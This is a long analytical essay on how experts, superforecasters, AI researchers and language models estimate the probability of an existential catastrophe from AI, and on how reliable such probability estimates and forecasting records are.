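
The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

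The experts seem to expect AI to add to the other dangers without changing them much. With rapid progress, they put the total risk at 15% and AI's part at 10%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, they put AI's part at 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5%.

AI's rank therefore depends on a forecast of how fast it will progress over the next four years. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts AI above all other causes combined. Under slow progress, other causes account for about 70% of the risk, so one of them could rank above AI. Nuclear war would, for example, if it made up half of that 70%.

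But the 67% covers every way AI could cause the catastrophe, not just unaligned AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so closely tied to other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a smaller share treated nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right. As in Ord's table, AI's share therefore depends partly on which cause a catastrophe is attributed to.

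The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the answers hint at the mix of causes. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. None of these requires an AI system with goals of its own. The mix could be different for a disaster that kills 800 million people, but misuse and accidents surely account for part of the 67%. However, a threshold based on deaths excludes a takeover in which few people die, which Ord's definition can include.

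Experts' estimates have not risen with the progress in AI since 2022. The AI experts in the tournament gave 12% for a global catastrophe by 2100 without assuming anything about progress, while the 2026 panel gave 10% even if progress is rapid. The two groups contain different people, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that anyone has become less worried. According to another comment on the institute's announcement, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI risk a priority.

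### AI researchers' 5%

The most widely quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

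A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16%, more than three times the median of 5%, so headlines could report either figure from the same data. The range of answers is more informative than either figure. Respondents ranged from seeing no risk to thinking catastrophe more likely than not.

The question was closer to Ord's definition than to the tournament's, because it included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But it covered only AI, and it included any way AI might cause either outcome. The 5% therefore supports the view that the risk is substantial, but it doesn't rank AI against other risks, since a researcher who gave 5% for AI might have given 10% for nuclear war.

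Several researchers objected to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because many questions reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that could outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face criticized the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI ethics. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from organizations connected with effective altruism.

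Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and about 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. The median answer was 5% or 10% for each of three versions of the question, one of which was limited to the next hundred years. The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

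That last result is strong evidence against the charge that worried people skewed the median by volunteering. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may not be based on much analysis. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis. Grace agrees that the answers are rough guesses, but rightly argues that they refute the common assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction.

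### What researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report a survey in which they deliberately did not ask for probabilities. They collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

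The 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided the categories. It counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, and disempowerment at 1.0%. Because one answer could belong to several categories, the three combined come to at most 8.4%, which would be about level with misinformation. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, likewise cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", though she still describes such fears as a small part of the picture.

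This result is consistent with the 2023 median of 5%. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI will spread many false stories during elections could name the second as their main worry. The open-ended question measures which dangers are on researchers' minds, and it compares AI's dangers only with one another. The result is good evidence that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

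The two teams have also criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Grace replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, although O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures fit the data, because the London team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and the final analysis included 4,260 responses (4.3%).

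*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons for the disagreement using a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but someone who holds both could be reported as either worried or skeptical.

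The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Of the whole group, 63% knew nothing about "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that different goals lead to the same means, or had only heard the term. Field infers that explaining such ideas better would help. But people who already think the danger is unlikely have little reason to read about it, so the skepticism could have come first. The experts who knew more about the arguments also aren't necessarily right about the danger.

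Opinion about policy seems to have moved further than the estimates. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in an autumn survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is evidence of unease, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher might want to slow down over a 2% risk of extinction or over job losses.

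### Safety leaders and the warnings of September 2026

People who work on existential risk give some of the highest estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in that field, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

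The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in their answers. The 25% is therefore not an estimate for AI alone, although many of those present work on AI safety. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. Some pointed out that it need not be a disaster if human values survive, while others counted only futures in which few or no human values survive.

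The organizers acknowledge that people at such a meeting usually already believe these risks deserve their attention. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people who shared a particular set of ideas, shown them essays promoting some of those ideas, and then reported the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The organizers replied that many attendees had formed their views long before and probably answered before reading much of the material.

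Even this group ranked unaligned AI below people using AI to seize power when deciding where to send more resources. On a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", the average was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power. They may have considered misaligned AI at least as dangerous but thought that it already received a larger share of the field's money and staff.

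Some forecasters are about as worried as the safety leaders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate by Samotsvety, a forecasting group, of a 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. This is one of the few estimates that concern the same danger as Ord's. The paper also cites a 75% estimate from the AI Futures Project, but that is the probability of catastrophe if developers go ahead at full speed, so it isn't comparable with estimates that allow for a slowdown.

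Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was one of several public warnings in September 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Others gave no figure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

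Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums, not best guesses, so their figures cannot be averaged with the survey results. The period an estimate covers also matters. A 10% risk in every decade would amount to about 65% over a century, although the risk might well be concentrated in the years when advanced AI first appears. None of the four compared AI with another danger in these remarks. The remarks show that some people who know the technology well are very worried, but people who are not worried had much less reason to speak up that month.

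### Language models' 10%

In November 2026 Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at every available setting for reasoning length. The median estimate was 10%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' 0% to 70%. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

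Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, so they don't amount to 241 more experts agreeing with Ord. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes Ord's book, the 2023 survey and years of discussion about both. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, researchers or forecasters. Developers also shape how a model answers sensitive questions.

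A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors in n estimates have an average correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 241 models are worth about two. The same applies to people who read the same books and attend the same meetings, though probably less strongly.

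The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the danger, but they may also reflect more exposure to the published debate. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. Kauk's experiment is useful mainly as a record of what people will hear if they ask an AI system about the risk. The answers suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among human experts.

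### How selection and wording change the answer

The estimates differ partly because different kinds of people made them. This is clearest in the tournament, where superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions. The participants may not be typical of their fields. Readers of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

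But large differences also appear when similar people answer a slightly different question. The following comparisons change one thing at a time:

| What changes | Comparison | Medians | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Superforecasters and AI experts, on extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | 8 |
| The outcome | Superforecasters, on extinction and on the death of 10% of humanity from AI by 2100 | 0.38% and 2.13% | 6 |
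| The assumed progress | The 2026 experts, with slow and with rapid progress | 2% and 10% | 5 |
| The period | AI experts, on extinction from AI by 2050 and by 2100 | 1.1% and 3% | 3 |

Only the first row shows a disagreement. In the others, the same group gives different answers to different questions. Two such changes together could turn 1% into 15% or more, so comparing headline figures is of little use without knowing what each person was estimating.

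The format of the answer can matter even more. The institute also surveyed members of the public, and those who estimated extinction risk as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who used percentages. This is probably because being asked for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. Someone who means "very unlikely" may then write 1% or 5%, when they might have chosen one in a million if asked for odds. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who had usually considered the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. The tournament didn't test whether it was. The researchers in the 2023 survey may have been more susceptible to the effect, since many had hardly thought about the question.

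Surveys that use words instead of numbers are also hard to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet the public in the 2026 panel gave only a 35% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The samples and periods differ, but some people who choose "somewhat likely" evidently don't mean "more than 50%".

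The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports another survey, in which 61% of national security practitioners put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One person's limit might be 1% and another's 30%, so the result indicates how many found the risk hard to accept, but not how large they thought it was.

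If a question's wording shifts the estimates for every danger by a similar factor, it affects their size more than their order. Wording can still change the order if it raises the estimate for one danger more than the others, as the threshold of 10% of humanity does for nuclear war and a broad definition of "AI-related" does for AI. A direct test of Ord's ranking would ask the same people to estimate the risk from unaligned AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war over the same century, and would count a permanent loss of control even if nobody died. The tournament came closest, but its definition of extinction excludes such outcomes, which help to put AI first in Ord's table.

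## How reliable the probability estimates are

People who estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI have no comparable records, no tested theory and no feedback on earlier forecasts of the same kind. By contrast, a meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain has records of thousands of similar days and a well-tested theory of the atmosphere. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained about 10% of the time.

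In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, because of these gaps, governments should not act on such numbers (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they don't object to forecasts of AI risk as academic research. But they argue that a government owes a justification to the people whose freedom it restricts. If it stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who lose out can fairly ask where the probability came from.

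### Past cases and tested theories

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates how often something happens. A car insurer, for example, might use past accidents among drivers in a customer's city. A different set of drivers might give an estimate 20% higher or lower, which an insurer can tolerate.

The choice of reference class can determine the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Fodor, in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, points to the long and poor record of predictions that the world is about to end. That record would suggest a probability close to zero, while the history of species that met a more capable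 competitor would suggest a high one. Neither class fits well, because the record could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, which would leave no one to record it, and most species did not design their competitors.

Even for ordinary political events, forecasters must use judgment to decide which past cases are comparable. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and helped organize the 2022 tournament, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. A forecaster could treat this as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each of these categories still contains real cases to count. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the tournament's superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where the past was a clear guide, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares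 an emergency. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

A large set of past cases may not make an estimate reliable either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a regular mathematical pattern, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this result seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more. The probability could be a thousand times lower if the true curve bent down only slightly, and new weapons could make it much higher.

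A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed the impact of an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and physics relates an impact's energy to its frequency and its effects. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't help predict whether people would lose control of the machine.

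The lack of a tested theory also affects what people argue about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that more data about today's systems will not settle the dispute unless someone can show what those data imply about later systems.

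A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also argued that forecasters can't estimate AI risk by assuming that nobody tries to prevent it, as astronomers can for asteroids and climate scientists more or less can for emissions. People create the danger from AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two forecasters who agree about the technology may therefore give different probabilities because they expect different amounts of safety work.

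### Feedback on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record would not make these estimates more trustworthy, even though people often trust a forecaster who has a good record but can't fully explain a judgment. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event in a large set, and these probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster reports them exactly. The other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

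The second forecaster's mistake is enormous for rare events but hardly affects the overall score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001, while a forecast of 60% for something that does happen gets 0.4² = 0.16, which is 1,600 times as much. Luck on ordinary questions therefore outweighs the difference between the two forecasters. They would each need to make about a trillion forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, they would each need about a hundred million.

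Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. This is too strong, because a different test could detect it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

so they were probably too high. The real difficulty is finding 300 events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for skill at forecasting them to carry over, which is the problem of the reference class again. Larger errors are also easier to find. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own formula, exposing someone who never goes below 10% would take about ten thousand forecasts with the logarithmic score. Their calculation is therefore better at showing that a record can't separate 1% from one in a million than at casting doubt on every high estimate.

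They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who is unsure can limit this risk by choosing a number near the top of the plausible range. Future estimates could also converge without new evidence, because forecasters can now start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them slightly.

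### What unreliability implies

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people who refuse to give a number are still judging the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, who tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, also make a forecast, though a vaguer one, when they say that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different people, but people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

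Numbers can also show what would change someone's mind. Suppose one person puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and another at one in a million. The first also gives an 80% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a country's power grid within five years, while the second gives a 1% chance. After five years, at least one of them will probably have a reason to reconsider. Forecasts can be useful in this way even for events with few precedents. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion in February 2022.

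But the people forecasting the invasion could follow troop movements, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. The cyberattack would also be only indirect evidence, since a destructive attack by human criminals wouldn't show that AI systems will seek control. The two sides partly agree, because Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. Both sides could accept that intermediate events are worth forecasting and still disagree about whether a probability of extinction adds anything.

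None of this is a reason to assume that the risk is low. Another reader of the essay objected that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately examined only the reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their figures. That principle is about who has to make the case for a policy, and it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

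Asking for "conservative" estimates doesn't help, because people use the word in opposite senses. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, which reproduces part of *The Precipice*, gives Ord's example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard discussing whether an atomic bomb was possible. Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume the bomb would work and take precautions. Ord saw the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where half of the participants used "conservative assumptions" to mean that progress might be slow and the other half to mean that danger might arrive quickly.

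Uncertainty is no reason to assume a high risk either. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend feels that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything and answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower. *The basic argument for AI safety* similarly holds that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter there starts from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any particular decade. Recent progress is better evidence about timing than either assumption. There is much less evidence about whether AI would take control, and Ord's suggestion to start somewhere between 5% and 95% needs support from his other arguments to avoid the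 friend's mistake.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

In estimates like Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of several steps, even modest changes at each step have a large effect on the total:

| Probability of each step | Probability that all six happen |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

Raising the probability of every step from 80% to 90% doubles the result, and raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies the result by 34. Hardly any evidence could show whether the probability of a step such as "a hostile AI system would succeed" is 80% or 90%. The total can therefore look carefully calculated even though it depends on differences too small for anyone to justify.

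Multiplication also goes wrong if people treat connected steps as independent. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to titotal, Silver reached this figure by dividing the contest into six stages and giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning was wrong. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that will probably help in the later ones.

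An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% probability. Otherwise each has a 10% probability. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance of happening, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The true probability is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%

The solution is to estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened. The first step is still 50%, but if it happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second rises to 82% and the rest to about 90%. Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities, but a reader who estimates each step without assuming the earlier ones have happened will tend to get a total that is too low.

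Even a correct average can hide a very wide range of estimates. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps similar to Carlsmith's. The steps did not include when AI would arrive, because Bates wanted to estimate the risk once AI exists. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers.

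About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Most results were low because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer makes the whole product low. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the final answer is 100%. The geometric mean of the results, an average that gives more weight to very low values, was 1.6%.

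This doesn't make 1.6% a better estimate of the risk than 18.7%. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5%, and a person deciding whether to accept the risk should use that figure. The geometric mean is only about 7%. Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the spread of the estimates. If the risk is probably small but might be enormous, finding out which is true could be worth more than preparing for a medium-sized risk.

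Bates also admits that the simulations work only if the steps are independent. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a hostile system to be difficult to stop. The simulations mix that person's answers with an optimist's, so some of the combinations may describe a future that none of the 42 people believed in.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Every estimate so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The chance that it isn't is called model uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it:

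P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only probability the argument itself can provide. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand. Multiplying these two numbers gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

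One in a thousand is a generous assumption about how rarely experts make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would end in retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never reach that point. Errors can also occur at several levels:

- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.
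- **The model.** An American nuclear test in 1954 released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million, because the designers had left out one of the reactions.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

The problem is especially clear in the debate over particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider in New York at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3% chance of at least one, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival,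 without allowing for the fact that we couldn't have observed any other outcome. The corrected analysis gave a still lower risk, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, and no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

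When an estimate is higher, model uncertainty can lower it instead of raising it. The first row of the table below is the example from Ord and colleagues. The second row starts from Fodor's estimate for AI and the third from Ord's, and both use levels of doubt chosen only for illustration.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
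| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 0.05% | 20% | 5% | about 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |

A modest doubt about Fodor's reasoning multiplies his estimate by twenty, while a much larger doubt about Ord's cuts his almost in half. The lower an estimate is, the more confident we must be in the argument for it. A 95% estimate of catastrophe also requires a very reliable argument, because almost any alternative would lower it.

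Doubt about the argument behind an estimate can raise a low estimate further than it can lower a high one. A reader who is 90% sure that Ord's argument for a 10% risk is unsound, and who sees no danger if it is, would still be left with a risk of 1%. But this calculation doesn't prove that the risk is at least 1%, because someone could also reject the 10% figure or have even less confidence in the argument. Ord's figure is meant to express his overall belief, so it may already allow for mistakes in his reasoning. If it does, lowering it again would count the same doubt twice.

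The formula also needs the probability that the model is wrong and the risk if it is, both of which are very hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that neither number can be estimated from the model itself. In medicine and physics, retractions and past errors give at least a rough idea of how often such work is wrong. Nobody has a similar record for arguments about advanced AI.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion would make the estimates more reliable, since the conclusion could be wrong only if all of them failed. A later safety analysis, for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, used several arguments about tiny black holes. It argued that they would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they did neither, they would already have destroyed certain kinds of stars that astronomers can still see. The main estimates for AI don't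 have this kind of independent support. Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues largely rearrange the same considerations, so a mistake about alignment would affect both.

### The field's forecasting record

AI researchers' early forecasts were much too optimistic. Ord writes that a small group met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to begin building machines as intelligent as people, and that many researchers had given up on that goal by the 1980s. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that many of the others saw recent progress as more of the same hype. Astral Codex Ten quotes his explanation that an industry rarely starts understating its progress after overstating it for decades, though he thought AI had done so.

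The results support him. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all those with known answers by the middle of that year. Four concerned what AI would be able to do. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition problems, MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. It reached that level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

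| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. They also expected the most expensive training run before the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, a 2023 leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. People inside the field made similar mistakes. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, recalls in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that in 2021 he predicted a score of only 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

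Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule of continuing the trend.

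The experts' better results on AI may not mean that they understood it better. In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI and climate experts were different people, but their results could also reflect a general tendency among experts to expect fast progress in their own field. McCluskey also says he didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met.

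More recent forecasts over shorter periods have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
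| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores fairly accurately but were much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They also underestimated one serious risk, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from "medium" to "high", which it did. A "high" rating means that a model could substantially help someone with only basic training create such a threat. These forecasters had been unusually impressed by AI from the start. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance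 of an extremely bad outcome.

Expectations about advanced AI itself have changed even more. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that skeptics mainly argued that AI probably wouldn't match human abilities for decades and that trying to regulate research immediately would be a mistake. Those who warned of the danger agreed that advanced AI was "decades, not years" away, and usually asked for more alignment research instead of regulation. Six years later, in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for "transformative" AI, meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. He couldn't rule out their arrival within nine months, and he now favored a moratorium on building superintelligence.

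The view of 2020 may still prove correct, since advanced AI doesn't exist yet and "decades" will have been right if it arrives in 2040. The 10% chance that experts gave for 2025 in the 2016 survey wasn't an obvious mistake either, because events with a probability of 10% usually don't happen. But the two sides had agreed on the timing, and people who thought the danger could wait can no longer argue from that agreement with much confidence.

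### Why this says little about catastrophe

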